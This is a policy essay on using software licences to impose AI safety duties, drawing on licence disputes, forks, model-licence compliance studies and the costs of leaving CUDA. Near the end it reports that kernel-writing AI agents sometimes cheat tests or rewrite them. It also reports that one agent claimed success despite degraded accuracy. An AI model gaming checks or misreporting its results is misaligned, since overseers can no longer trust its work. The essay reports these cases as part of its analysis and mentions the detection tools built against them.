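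Critics also say ethical terms are too vague. Mitchell points out that lawyers routinely put words such as "reasonable" in commercial contracts, and that many creators use Creative Commons' ban on commercial use even though its boundary is imprecise. He accepts that uncertainty can put off well-meaning large organisations, but partly blames their own blanket rules about which licences employees may use. A licence could reassure them with a "safe harbour", a provision that clearly permits certain kinds of organisation to use the software.

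Mitchell regards the Open Source Definition as a political document that people can revise. Its defenders already accept copyleft, which he considers an ethical rule too. In *Heather Meeker on “Ethos Licensing”*, Mitchell (2019) made the same point to Meeker, a sceptical open-source lawyer. His earlier *Ethical Subcommons Starter Kit* (2019) proposed that developers who share a moral concern build their own pool of software under their own terms, and named ethical AI development as one possible purpose.

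The movement's supporters also hoped that public demand for ethical products would lead businesses to accept the licences, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2020). Ehmke and a colleague stood for OSI's board in March 2020 and lost, but 35% of voting members supported them. *Thoughts on the subject of ethical licenses* (DeVault, 2020) quotes an email in which Ehmke acknowledged that a "strong contingent" of her own working group doubted that licensing was the best strategy.

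Mitchell's arguments work well for a developer who wants to avoid contributing to harm, but less well for someone who wants to change an industry. When accused of imposing his values, he replies that people who dislike the terms can choose other software or write their own. But a universal safety duty fails if the most careless developers can avoid it that way and do so.

### React's patent clause

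The closest precedent for a condition on an AI framework comes from React, a free library for building web pages. Facebook (now Meta), which also created PyTorch, first released React under the Apache licence, then switched to a BSD licence with a separate patent grant. Anyone who sued Facebook for patent infringement lost the patent rights to React, even if the lawsuit had nothing to do with React. This made the clause much broader than the one in Apache 2.0. A safety duty would similarly let an owner withdraw permission because of conduct that didn't involve copying the software.

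The clause made no practical difference to most users. Companies that lost the patent rights could still use React under the BSD licence, though Facebook might then sue them over its patents. RedMonk's *Facebook’s About Face* (2017) quotes the general counsel of Automattic, the company behind WordPress.com, who thought the clause mattered mainly to companies that had large patent portfolios and sued others aggressively. Meeker (2017), in *Don’t Over-REACT to the Facebook Patents License*, considered the controversy more partisan than practical.

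The Apache Software Foundation nevertheless barred the licence in July 2017 and gave its projects until 31 August to remove the code. Its *ASF 3rd Party License Policy* says the clause passed risks on to users in a way that unfairly favoured Facebook, whereas the foundation wants anyone to be able to reuse its software under the Apache terms alone. Greg Stein, speaking for the foundation, told WP Tavern that it had acted for policy reasons and that the two licences were legally compatible.

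Facebook quickly changed the licence of RocksDB, a less widely used database engine, but not React's. In August, Facebook's *Explaining React's license* defended the clause as protection against baseless lawsuits and accepted that some developers might leave. In September, Matt Mullenweg, a founder of WordPress, announced that WordPress would rewrite its new editor without React, which would delay the editor by at least a few weeks. His own company was comfortable with the clause, but he didn't want to pass it on to WordPress users, who ran perhaps a quarter of the world's websites.

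Facebook gave in on 22 September, 35 days after refusing to change the licence, and moved React to MIT. In *Relicensing React, Jest, Flow, and Immutable.js*, Facebook admitted that many teams had already chosen an alternative and that it didn't expect to win them back. One immediately available alternative was Preact, an MIT-licensed library that Meshed Insights' *Apache Bans Facebook’s License Combo* (2017) mentions several people had recommended as a replacement.

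Two organisations that redistributed React did much to make Facebook back down. Projects that package PyTorch, such as Debian, or build on it, such as vLLM, could put similar pressure on the PyTorch Foundation. A safety clause that applied equally to Meta would avoid the complaint that it favoured the owner. But the Apache Software Foundation also rejects any licence with significant restrictions beyond those in Apache 2.0, so it would probably reject a safety clause even if it were easy to comply with.

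### Companies that restricted their competitors

Most of the recent changes have had a commercial motive. Cloud companies were selling open-source programs as services, and the smaller companies that wrote the programs wanted less competition or a share of the money. *The New Dynamics of Open Source* (Foster, 2024) counted about 18 projects that such companies had moved to non-open-source licences since 2018.

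MongoDB was among the first to change its terms. In October 2018 it moved its database from the AGPL to the Server Side Public License (SSPL), which requires anyone who sells the program as a service to publish the code for the whole service. No lasting fork followed. In January 2019 Amazon instead launched DocumentDB, its own database that accepts many of MongoDB's commands.

Elastic made a similar change to its search engine, Elasticsearch, on 3 February 2021. Amazon, which sold Elasticsearch to its cloud customers, released a fork called OpenSearch 68 days later, starting from the last version under Apache 2.0. Elastic's employees had written 96% of the code added in the previous year, so Amazon had to build a team almost from scratch. Amazon's regular contributors wrote 80% of the additions to OpenSearch in its first year, but 63% in the year before Amazon handed the project to the Linux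 Foundation in September 2024. Elastic had added the AGPL as a licensing option a few weeks earlier, making Elasticsearch open source again.

On 10 August 2023, HashiCorp restricted commercial use of Terraform, a tool for setting up cloud computers. More than 100 companies signed a protest, and a fork called OpenTofu began under the Linux Foundation 15 days later. There was even less reason to expect this fork to succeed, because HashiCorp's employees had written nearly all of Terraform's code and no previous contributor joined OpenTofu. But smaller companies paid for most of the work. Spacelift's employees wrote 55% of the additions in the first year, followed by those of Env0 and Scalr.

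Redis, a database that keeps data in memory for speed, promised in 2018 that it would always keep its BSD licence, but switched to a more restrictive one on 20 March 2024. Developers launched a fork, Valkey, eight days later. The 12 most active outside contributors had made 54% of the changes to Redis's code in the previous year. In the six months after the switch, no outsider made five or more. Most of the earlier contributors moved to Valkey, where they joined employees of Amazon, Google, Ericsson, Huawei and other companies. In May 2025 Redis added an open-source licence option, and its chief executive admitted that the restrictive licence had damaged relations with the community.

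Foster measured contributions, not users, so these figures don't show how many people switched to the forks. Evidence on revenue is also thin. RedMonk's *Software Licensing Changes and Their Impact on Financial Outcomes* (2024) examined MongoDB, Elastic, HashiCorp and Confluent, which had also restricted some of its software. Revenue kept rising after the changes but, where earlier figures existed, no faster than before. MongoDB's market value then grew greatly, while HashiCorp's fell. Four companies aren't enough to separate the effect of a licence change from other influences on sales, and three of them were RedMonk's clients. Redis claimed "record revenue growth" after its change, according to ITPro's *Redis insists license changes were the "only way to compete with Amazon"*.

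### Would a safety duty also provoke a fork?

| Project | Ease of replacement | Wealthy opponent | Severity of the term | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JSON software | Easy | None | Vague, and mild in practice | Apache barred it; main library dropped the clause in 2022 |
| React | Possible, but costly for large projects | WordPress's backers | Mild for nearly everyone | Withdrawn about ten weeks after Apache's ban |
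| Lerna | Easy; the old version remained available | Microsoft, Amazon and others on the list | Complete ban for 16 organisations | Withdrawn within a day |
| MongoDB | Harder; rivals could copy its commands | Amazon | Severe for companies selling it as a service | Amazon built an alternative; no lasting fork |
| Elasticsearch | Possible with a large team | Amazon | Severe for competing services | Fork in 68 days; open-source option after about three and a half years |
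| Terraform | Possible with a coalition | Several smaller rivals | Severe for competitors | Fork in 15 days |
| Redis | Easier; many contributors were outsiders | Amazon, Google and others | Severe for competing services | Fork in eight days; open-source option after 14 months |

The severity of a new term doesn't predict the outcome very well. React's clause affected hardly anyone and lasted only about ten weeks after Apache's ban, while MongoDB's much harsher terms led to no lasting fork. In 2004 XFree86, then the standard display software for Linux, merely made its licence incompatible with the GPL, and that was enough for developers to move to a fork, X.org, and for the original to die out. A safety clause in PyTorch would probably create the same incompatibility.

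Lasting forks are nevertheless uncommon. Foster found only five among the recent cases, all following decisions by Elastic, HashiCorp or Redis. Each needed companies willing to pay programmers for years, and those companies were usually defending products that the new terms threatened. Most PyTorch users would have little reason to fund a fork, because a safety duty wouldn't threaten their businesses and many would be too small for it to apply to them.

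The largest AI developers might have a financial reason to fork a framework that imposed safety duties. A fork starts with a free copy of the old code, so it costs far less than writing a replacement. OpenTofu, the Terraform fork, had about 30 regular contributors in its first year. If a PyTorch fork needed 30 full-time engineers at $400,000 each (an invented figure), it would cost $12 million a year. A developer whose safety duties cost $20 million a year would save money even if it funded the fork alone. If the duties cost each developer $2 million a year, six would have to share the bill to break even. PyTorch is a much bigger project than Terraform and would probably need more people, but several of the companies that might object already employ PyTorch engineers. They could move those engineers to a fork, as the companies behind Valkey did.

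Losing even some users to a fork would undermine a safety duty more than it hurt Elastic. Elastic could lose Amazon and still earn money from its remaining customers. But if the developers of the most capable models left PyTorch for a fork, the duty would bind mainly the developers whose models posed the least danger.

Concern for their reputations could deter large developers from funding a fork. The companies that forked Redis could say they were protecting open source, whereas a company that funded a fork to avoid testing its models would look reckless. But if the wording of the safety clause broke the Open Source Definition, that company could also say it was protecting open source. If the large developers had helped write the testing requirement and were already doing the tests, a fork might never attract enough funding.

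None of the projects in the table imposed a safety duty, and the sample overstates how often users rebel, because people rarely write about licence changes that users accept. The cases are also much more relevant to PyTorch and JAX than to CUDA, because every fork began with an earlier version that anyone could lawfully copy and modify. CUDA is proprietary, so developers who disliked a new term would have no such version to fork and would need to replace the software, which is a much harder engineering problem.

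## Whether use restrictions on AI models survive reuse

Developers who dislike a licence term can ignore it or publish their own version of the software without it, rather than replacing the software or starting a fork, and probably nobody will notice. AI models are the best place to measure how often this happens, because since 2022 tens of thousands of them have carried use restrictions that later users should inherit, and many of these models are on Hugging Face.

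### How RAIL licences work

BLOOM, a language model from a research collaboration called BigScience, came with the first widely known licence to put the 2020 proposal for behavioural use licensing into practice. The licence (BigScience, 2022) let everyone copy, modify and share the model for free, but prohibited 13 uses, including breaking the law, exploiting minors, spreading false information to harm people, and predicting whether someone will commit a crime. It also prohibited "medical advice and medical results interpretation", so the company that writes letters to patients might not be able to use BLOOM, even if a doctor checked every letter.

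Anyone who shares BLOOM, or a model derived from it, must give recipients a copy of the licence and include the use restrictions in their own agreement "as an enforceable provision". Sharing includes giving people access through an API, so a company can't avoid these duties by keeping the model on its own servers, as it can under the ordinary GPL. Derived models include those made by distillation, which closes another gap that weakened other designs. The doubts about copyright in weights apply here too.

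Kyle Mitchell, the lawyer who defended ethical licences, was more critical of the duty to pass the restrictions on. In *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023), he points out that it requires people to make the restrictions enforceable but not to enforce them, and that it doesn't specify who could enforce them. A company could copy the clause into its contracts, ignore every violation and still comply. BigCode, the project behind the code-writing model StarCoder, later made permission explicitly conditional on obeying the restrictions, which gives an owner a stronger argument that a violation infringes copyright.

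The image generator Stable Diffusion followed in August 2022 with nearly the same licence. CompVis' *CreativeML Open RAIL-M* (2022) prohibits 11 uses, leaving out BLOOM's bans on impersonating people and on publishing machine-generated text without disclosing that a machine wrote it. Omitting the impersonation ban is odd for a program that can make pictures of real people. Stability AI (2023), which helped develop Stable Diffusion, nevertheless told Congress that the model was subject to "our ethical use license".

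A RAIL licence is an OpenRAIL if it allows any use, modification and distribution apart from the listed restrictions. Other RAIL licences limit users to research. The RAIL Initiative offers OpenRAIL-S for AI source code, which is the closest there is to a use-restricted licence for a framework. Anyone who uses the code or makes derivative works from it must obey the restrictions, but they don't have to test anything.

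### Llama, Gemma and the return to permissive licences

Meta and Google used similar methods for Llama and Gemma, their families of open-weight models, but also gave themselves the right to end the licence. Meta's *Llama 3.2 Community License Agreement* (2024) and Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* compare with the first RAIL licences as follows:

| | BLOOM and Stable Diffusion | Llama 3.2 | Gemma before version 4 |
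|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Listed in the licence | Listed in a separate policy | Listed in a separate policy |
| What a distributor must pass on | A copy of the licence, and the restrictions as an enforceable term | A copy of the agreement, a notice, and the words "Built with Llama" | A copy of the agreement, a notice, and the restrictions as an enforceable term |
| Models trained on its outputs | Covered if meant to perform similarly | Must have names beginning with "Llama" | Covered if meant to perform similarly |
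| Owner's power over violators | May restrict use, remotely or otherwise | May end the licence | May end the licence, or restrict use remotely or otherwise |

Some of Meta's terms have little to do with harm. Companies that had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 3.2 came out need separate permission to use it. Llama 3's license also prohibited using the model to improve other language models, but Meta dropped that ban three months later, according to Mitchell's *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (2024). Meta's *Llama 4 Community License Agreement* still requires users to follow an acceptable use policy.

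Google, by contrast, released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 on 2 April 2026, making it the first Gemma model without use restrictions. By then, people had downloaded Gemma models more than 400 million times and made over 100,000 variants. Google's *Gemma 4* (2026) says that developers could now build "without the need to navigate prescriptive terms of service". The old terms still cover the earlier models, but a developer who dislikes those terms can use the newer, more capable model instead.

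The Chinese company DeepSeek similarly placed use restrictions on its V3 model but released R1 under the MIT licence. Some other publishers have followed Nvidia in adopting OpenMDW, the permissive model licence. By the end of August 2026, 12 groups of publishers had released 48 models or sets of models under it, according to *OpenMDW momentum shows the open AI stack taking shape* (cross, 2026). Nvidia released 30 of them, and the other publishers included the US developers Arcee AI and Poolside. The trend isn't universal, since Stable Diffusion went from a RAIL licence to an open-source one and back.

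Restrictions can also hinder an owner's own later work. The research institute Ai2 released Dolma, a training dataset, with use restrictions and then removed them, which allowed it to release the OLMo models trained on Dolma under Apache 2.0. A framework owner that imposed restrictions would cause the same difficulty for every open-source project that used its code. But part of the pressure on model developers to drop restrictions comes from their many rivals, and an owner whose software was hard to replace would face less of it.

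### How many developers adopted the restrictions

McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2024), in *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption*, counted the licences on Hugging Face. RAIL licences covered 209 model repositories in September 2022, 4,035 in January 2023 and 41,700 in January 2024. By then they made up 24.0% of the 174,163 repositories that had a licence, second to Apache's 38.1%. They ranked fourth by downloads, so many of the most popular models didn't use them.

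The growth came largely from a few famous models and their derivatives. Text-to-image models used RAIL licences more than any other type of model, because of Stable Diffusion. Many of the 41,700 repositories may therefore be evidence that the duty to pass on restrictions works as intended. They are weaker evidence that developers liked the restrictions, since anyone who modifies Stable Diffusion has to keep them and may copy the licence label without thinking.

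McDuff and colleagues also interviewed four experienced developers who had released well-known projects under such licences. The developers wanted to share their work but worried about how people would use it. One called licensing "not our expertise", and several suggested tools that would build a licence from a questionnaire. All four had already chosen restrictions, so we can't learn from their answers why most developers didn't.

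The study then sorted 77 clauses from seven licences into 22 types. Almost all the licences covered discrimination, disinformation and breaking the law, and nearly every clause was a simple ban. The clearest exception was the Llama 2 terms, which required developers to tell users about any known dangers of their AI system. This is a safety duty, though a developer who never tests a system may not know of any dangers to disclose.

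A year later, McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) found in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* that 12.1% of licensed models had use-restricted licences, while 61.5% had open-source licences. The site had almost 650,000 licensed models, so about 79,000 had use-restricted licences. That number had nearly doubled since January 2024 while the share had halved, although the two studies may have defined the category slightly differently.

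They also examined 308 licences made with the RAIL Initiative's licence generator in its first 14 months. Nearly half covered source code, which suggests some demand for restrictions beyond models. However, users chose the fewest optional restrictions for source code, and making a licence takes much less commitment than getting others to accept it.

### Terms lost between one model and the next

Developers often train existing models further on their own data. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced which of the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face were derived from others. They compared the licence labels in 320,065 pairs of a model and its derivative, and found that the label had changed in 14.98% of pairs, or about 48,000.

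The 85% figure isn't a survival rate for restrictions, because Apache 2.0 and MIT account for more than 60% of all licence labels on the site, and a developer who starts with an Apache model has little reason to change its label. Laufer and colleagues didn't publish a single survival rate for restrictive licences, but they could arrange the 20 most common licences in an order that accounted for 84% of the changes. That order runs broadly from Gemma, Llama and RAIL terms towards permissive and copyleft licences. When developers changed a Gemma label, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT.

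Some of these changes probably broke the original terms. The Gemma terms let people add their own conditions to a derived model but require them to keep Google's restrictions. The next developer to see a plain MIT label would assume that no such restrictions exist. Laufer and colleagues infer that the pressure towards openness is stronger than developers' fear of legal action.

Labels can also be wrong. While counting OpenMDW releases, cross found that a model from the Chinese research institute BAAI had the OpenMDW licence in its files, but its label on the site at times named a different licence. A derived model labelled MIT might also include the Gemma terms in its files. But many developers will read only the label, so a restriction that appears only in the files may have little effect on them.

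Some downstream developers do keep the restrictions. The Freedom of Development Project's *Fair AI Public License 1.0-SD* contains a list of prohibited uses solely to make it compatible with Stable Diffusion's licence. The project acknowledges that, because of the list, this version is not a free-software licence, and advises people to use it only when releasing a model derived from Stable Diffusion.

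### Terms lost between models and applications

Most people encounter a model inside an application. *From Hugging Face to GitHub* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces licences into applications, starting with data on 1.6 million models and 365,000 datasets. The researchers selected the 9,112 models with more than 20 "likes" and searched for their names in Python code on GitHub, the main site for sharing source code. They then used a program to check whether the code loaded the model or just mentioned it in a comment. This left 136,375 code repositories using 6,999 models.

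Jewitt and colleagues examined 362,424 links between a model and a repository that used it, comparing the model's licence with the repository's. They flagged 128,568 links (35.5%) as conflicts. Only 0.4% of the repositories that used models with machine-learning licences, such as RAIL, had a licence of the same kind. Almost all the rest had permissive licences.

This 0.4% does not measure how many developers comply with the models' terms. Suppose the letter-writing company builds its program on Llama and publishes its own code under MIT. The MIT licence covers the screens and instructions the company wrote, while Meta's terms still cover Llama. The company has done nothing wrong if it passes on Meta's agreement with the model, but its repository could look as if it had dropped the restrictions. Jewitt and colleagues note that an application's own code may have a different licence as long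 as the application includes the model's terms.

The company may not have shared a copy of the model, because an application on GitHub often contains only the model's name and an instruction to download it from Hugging Face. Whoever runs the program gets the model from there, along with whatever licence the model's owner has posted. The duty to pass on a copy of the terms might then not apply to the company, though it would if the company ran the program as a service for clinics.

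The 35.5% figure depends heavily on how one treats moves from a machine-learning licence to a permissive one, which account for 109,214 of the conflicts. Without them, the rate falls to 5.3%. Two older sets of compatibility rules, which weren't designed for use restrictions, flagged 3.2% and 1.1% of the same links. The true share of breaches could be well below 35.5%, and finding it would require reading what each application passes on to its users.

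Copyleft seems to have survived better. Of the repositories that used a copyleft model, 25.3% also had a copyleft licence, about four times the share among all repositories in the audit (6.3%). The equivalent figures for machine-learning licences are 0.4% and 0.2%. Part of the difference may come from developers who already prefer copyleft and look for models that use it. Programmers have also had decades to learn what the GPL requires, and a new safety licence would start without that advantage.

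### The simplest duties

In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) avoided some of these problems by studying the easiest obligation in software licensing, which is the requirement in permissive licences to keep the licence text and copyright notices when redistributing a work. They searched for both items in the files of datasets, models and applications under MIT, BSD or Apache 2.0 licences.

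| | Number examined | Full licence text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Datasets on Hugging Face | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models on Hugging Face | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications on GitHub | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Lack of money or lawyers can't explain the low figures for models, since only seven of 462 models and datasets from 15 of the most-followed organisations on Hugging Face had both items. Jewitt and colleagues think the websites' designs are partly responsible. On GitHub, developers usually put a file called LICENSE beside their code. On Hugging Face, they usually name a licence in the model's description and leave out its text. Hugging Face asks for the text in its policy but lets people upload a model without it.

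The audit then checked whether applications kept the notices of the few models that had both items. Only 121 of 2,104 links to applications, or 5.75%, preserved the model's copyright notice. This result rests on a small group of models, and the program searched for exact wording, so it would have missed a paraphrased notice. Applications that only download a model may again have had no duty to include its notice. Even so, the rate is far below the 80% in the earlier invented example of terms passing from a framework owner to a clinic.

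The audit shows that people neglect duties that take almost no effort. Many of them must be unaware of these duties or confident that no one will check, and making a safety duty easy to meet wouldn't solve either problem. A missing notice doesn't show that anyone used a model harmfully, however. A developer can forget to credit Google and still use Gemma harmlessly, for example to translate recipes.

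### Which figure is the better guide to a framework licence

PyTorch is ordinary software, so the 74.2% for GitHub applications better indicates whether its licence would reach its users than the 3.2% for models. Developers commonly install PyTorch from PyPI, the main public collection of Python packages, where one study that Jewitt and colleagues cite found incomplete licence information in 13.43% of packages. A developer who installs PyTorch also gets its licence directly from the project, so nobody in between has to pass it on.

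But a developer can receive a licence and ignore its requirements. The 74.2% figure measures whether applications include their own licence and copyright notice, which developers may want to protect themselves. It is weak evidence of whether they would run a test for somebody else's benefit.

The figures for models matter more if the safety duty has to follow the finished model. Suppose PyTorch's licence required everyone who deployed a PyTorch-trained model to report accidents. The developer would have to attach that duty to the model, and the letter-writing company would have to find it there and tell the clinics. The duty would pass through Hugging Face, where most models lack even their own licence text. It would be less likely to get lost if the framework owner placed it on whoever trains the model and required them to fulfil it before release.

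### Evidence that restrictions change behaviour

The best evidence that labels and notices sometimes affect what people do comes from companies that check licences before using a model. SK Telecom's *BigScience RAIL Guide* uses examples to explain the BLOOM restrictions to the Korean telecoms company's employees. If an AI system recommends job applicants and a human makes the final decision, the guide requires the company's open-source office to review the project. It also tells employees who adapt BLOOM to apply the same restrictions to the new model.

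The guide is evidence that a use restriction can add a step to a company's decisions, but it doesn't record whether the office ever rejected or redesigned a hiring tool. The company might have been careful even without the licence, since discrimination in hiring can be illegal.

Databricks, which hosts other companies' models for its business customers, lists the licence and acceptable use policy for each model, including several versions of Llama. It makes customers responsible for complying. Meta's terms have therefore passed through Databricks to its customers, as a flow-down clause should ensure. It is much harder to find out whether those customers read the policies or would have acted differently without them.

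None of the studies of Hugging Face compared the amount of misuse with and without a restriction. Gemma offers a possible comparison, because Google removed the restrictions with Gemma 4. If the restrictions had deterred people, the uses they prohibited should have become more common after that. But Gemma 4 is also more capable and may attract different users, and many of these uses happen on private computers, where researchers can't count them. People have widely used Stable Diffusion to make sexual images without consent, which shows that a ban can fail badly but not how many people it deterred.

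### What software can check

Software can find many missing or conflicting terms. Jewitt and colleagues built a prototype called LicenseRec, which compares an application's licence with those of the models and datasets it uses. It could suggest at least one compatible licence for 86.4% of the conflicts it flagged between models and applications. Most of the remaining cases would require the developer to choose a different model. However, LicenseRec depends on accurate licence labels, and its suggestions change only the application's licence, so a company could adopt one and continue a prohibited use.

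McDuff and colleagues consider tools for tracking how people actually use models "severely lacking". A scanner can detect that a program contains a restricted model, but not whether someone is using it to harass people. They suggest public channels for reporting violations, hidden fingerprints that identify a copied model, and watermarks that mark its outputs. These could help an owner trace a model after a complaint, but someone would still have to judge whether the use was forbidden and take action.

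Software could check some positive duties more easily than these bans. If a licence required developers to publish test results in a standard format, a scanner could look for the file and check that it had the right date and model name. The scanner couldn't assess the quality of the tests, but it would identify developers who had published nothing. A scan of a harasser's code, by contrast, is unlikely to reveal the harassment.

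Hugging Face could check a model's licence and safety test results before accepting an upload. It already records which model a new one was derived from, if the developer declares it, and could refuse a Gemma derivative labelled with an MIT licence or a large model without test results. If Nvidia completes its purchase of the site, it will be able to impose these checks on far more developers than are likely to read a licence. Developers could still post their models elsewhere or leave the original model undeclared.

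## How hard CUDA and the frameworks are to replace

Nvidia could use the CUDA licence to impose a safety duty only on developers who would lose more by leaving CUDA than by complying. In the earlier invented example, switching cost $200 million. The real cost varies greatly between developers and has been falling. In 2026 Meta and Anthropic both described moving large AI workloads to AMD's chips, with AI agents doing part of the work.

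### What ties a program to CUDA

A program that uses an Nvidia chip passes its heavy calculations to kernels, small programs that run on the chip. Developers write kernels in CUDA's version of C++ and compile them into instructions that only Nvidia's chips can execute. They also tune kernels to the chip's design. Nvidia's chips run the parallel strands of a calculation in groups of 32, while AMD's MI350X uses groups of 64. A kernel with the number 32 fixed in its code may still work on the AMD chip after translation, but it will probably be slow.

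Most programs also call Nvidia's libraries of ready-made kernels, such as cuBLAS for multiplying matrices and cuDNN for neural networks. Introl's *NVIDIA's Unassailable Position* says Nvidia's debugging tools and the engineers who have built careers on CUDA also make it hard to replace. It argues that a rival chip's 20% advantage on paper can become a 20% disadvantage once a company has rebuilt everything around it.

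The company that writes letters for clinics would have little to rebuild if it ran a downloaded model through vLLM. It would have no kernels of its own, and it could change chips once vLLM's developers supported the new ones well enough. A developer that trains large models with its own kernels would have much more to rebuild.

### AMD's chips and ROCm

ROCm, AMD's mostly open-source counterpart to CUDA, includes tools that translate CUDA code into a similar language called HIP. AMD found that its translator preserved up to 81% of the CUDA code in an internal test on a program for steering radio beams. AMD chose the example, and the remaining 19% may well have needed most of the work.

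Meta has published much better evidence. *Architecting for Hardware Diversity* (Zhang, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes how engineers from Meta and AMD moved the training of recommendation models, which predict what users will click on, to tens of thousands of AMD's MI350X chips. On average across a representative set of models, the AMD chips trained at 101% of the speed of Nvidia's B200. The engineers reached this speed only by changing the models to use the AMD chip's larger memory and retuning the kernels, which made training up to 1.5 times as fast as a direct port.

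The comparison slightly favours AMD, because Meta limits the B200 to 750 watts to allow air cooling, while the standard version uses 1,000. Recommendation models also differ from language models. Zhang and colleagues mention that Meta has optimised language-model training on more than 2,000 MI350X chips, but leave the results for later work.

CUDA is easier to replace for running a finished model than for training one. Meta already runs models on hundreds of thousands of AMD chips, and the types of model that can run on them account for over 60% of its production models, weighted by resource use.

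The chip-research firm SemiAnalysis once gave AMD no chance of catching Nvidia. By July 2026 its analysts Shan, Nishball and Xie (2026), in *Can AMD break the CUDA Moat?*, gave it "a great chance of success" if it solved its manufacturing problems and its shortage of chips for testing software. They found that AMD had nearly caught up for models running on a single server, but was less dependable for models running across many. In one set-up, the language model DeepSeek-R1 scored about 94% on a test of school mathematics, but only about 80% when handling 64 requests at once. AMD had declined to make a fix a priority. An earlier form of the same fault had produced fluent answers that were all wrong. A company using such a system to write to patients would have to catch these errors before sending its letters.

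### Translation layers and portable compilers

A translation layer could avoid much of the porting. One such layer, ZLUDA, lets programs already compiled for CUDA run on other companies' chips. Hsiao reported in *Nvidia restricts CUDA usage on third-party GPUs* (March 2024) that AMD funded the project and then withdrew, and that the code became open source. The CUDA licence restricts one way of building such a layer, but the Chinese chipmaker Moore Threads told its customers that its conversion tool was independent of CUDA and not covered by Nvidia's terms.

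Developers of a translation layer must keep up with every CUDA release, and a kernel tuned for an Nvidia chip may still run slowly on another. Meta instead translated its source code so its engineers could improve the code for AMD's hardware.

Portable compilers such as OpenAI's Triton let a developer write a kernel once and compile it for different chips. According to Built In's *The Next Wave of AI Infrastructure Must Target Nvidia’s CUDA Moat*, such tools deliver high performance without any rewriting. But some tuning still seems necessary, since Meta's engineers made both hand-written and compiler-generated kernels 1.6 to 2 times as fast by adapting them to the MI350X.

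Triton makes it easier to switch away from Nvidia's chips, but developers who keep using those chips are still bound by Nvidia's terms. Triton kernels still reach the chip through Nvidia's driver, which the CUDA licence covers.

### Models trained on Google's and Huawei's chips

Google trained Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, on its own TPUs using JAX, according to the model card. It therefore built one of the leading models of its time without CUDA or PyTorch. But Google has spent more than a decade developing TPUs, so its success is little guide to what switching would cost a company starting now.

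PyTorch users can now move to TPUs more easily with TorchTPU, which Google and Meta released in October 2026. *From GPU to TPU with Coding Agents* (Sun, Uchôa and Assunção, 2026) used it to train GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. Training was 1.86 times as fast as on Nvidia's L4 and cost 25% less per run. The L4 is a modest chip, so the result might not hold for the chips leading developers use.

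Huawei's equivalent of CUDA is called CANN. In 2024, Hsiao described it as early-stage and far behind CUDA in adoption. The next year, Huawei reported training Pangu Ultra, a language model with 135 billion parameters, on 8,192 of its Ascend chips. But the Financial Times reported in August 2025 that DeepSeek had failed to complete a training run on Ascend chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and had gone back to Nvidia's chips for training. Both reports are more than a year old, and Huawei has had time to improve its software since.

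### Leaving PyTorch or JAX

Leaving a framework is much easier than leaving CUDA. If PyTorch 2.16 came with a safety duty, a developer could fork version 2.15 the same day and keep the same chips and almost all the same code. The expense would come later, when somebody had to fix bugs in the fork and support new hardware.

Meeker's *Malus* cites a Linux Foundation estimate that a private fork takes an average of 5,160 hours per release, or $258,000. That works out to $50 an hour, far less than AI engineers earn. At $200 an hour and six releases a year (both invented figures), the annual cost would be about $6.2 million. PyTorch is also larger than most projects, so forking it could cost several times more.

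AMD's experience shows why companies try to avoid such forks. It had kept its own version of NIXL, an Nvidia library that moves data between chips when a model runs across several servers. Shan and colleagues describe this as a waste of engineering hours on something everyone else got for free. In June 2026 Nvidia's maintainers accepted AMD's changes into the main version, so AMD could stop maintaining its own. Meta likewise contributed its AMD-related improvements to PyTorch, Triton and ROCm.

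An old copy also misses later improvements. SemiAnalysis' *AMD MI355X Qwen3.5 397B-A17B Inference* reports that newer software raised the amount of text the same AMD chip could produce with the same model by up to 19 times in three months. Gains this large probably come only soon after a model's release, but new models are released often.

### What AI agents can port

Researchers have tested AI on writing kernels, the most specialised part of the work. The best-known benchmark, KernelBench, gives a model calculations written in PyTorch and requires it to produce correct, fast CUDA kernels. *LLM4LLM* (2026) compiles several systems' results on KernelBench's second difficulty level. *AMDKernelVault* (2026) tests similar skills on AMD's chips. Sun and colleagues had an agent, Claude Code, move ten whole research projects from Nvidia's chips to TPUs.

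| Task | AI system | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn PyTorch into CUDA kernels | KernelSkill | 100% correct, and 2.82 times as fast as ordinary PyTorch on average |
| Turn PyTorch into AMD kernels | GPT-5 | 75.5% compiled, 24.0% correct |
| Improve existing AMD kernels | GPT-5 | 87% correct |
| Write Triton kernels for AMD chips | Claude Sonnet 4 | 29.8% correct after three rounds |
| Move a whole project to TPUs | Claude Code with Opus 5.5 | Eight of ten projects kept their original purpose |

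The low AMD scores come from 2025 models, which are well behind today's best. The scores also seem to reflect a shortage of training examples. After training on AMD code, a small model with 8 billion parameters got 34.0% of the PyTorch translations right, beating GPT-5.

The high scores also call for some caution. *LLM4LLM* warns that models can cheat by writing kernels that return the expected answers without doing the calculation. AMD has had the same trouble with its own agents. Shan and colleagues describe a tool that detects kernels that just print "PASS", and another that stops an agent from rewriting the test.

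Whole projects are a better guide to what a developer would face. In the TPU study, 53 of 70 attempts failed, 26 of them without an error message. Most successes took several tries, with an average of 2.4 human interventions per project. The agent was cheap, with a median charge of $9.74.

In another test, Sun and colleagues had the agent spread training over four TPUs. The program finished normally and the agent reported success, but the model's accuracy had dropped from 86.53% to 84.89%. A software library had limited the size of each chip's update before averaging the updates instead of afterward. The researchers found the fault only because they had the original result for comparison. Of the 148 projects they collected, only seven came with tests written by their developers.

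Companies report faster progress than these studies might suggest. In an investor presentation before its stock-market listing, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos Preview had cut the work of adopting AMD's MI355X from as much as 12 months to about three days. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude Mythos Preview cut AMD MI355X onboarding*, reports that Claude wrote almost all the kernels. The three-day figure covers only prompt processing, the stage at which a model reads a request, and only for one model. It does not cover generating the answer or training a new model.

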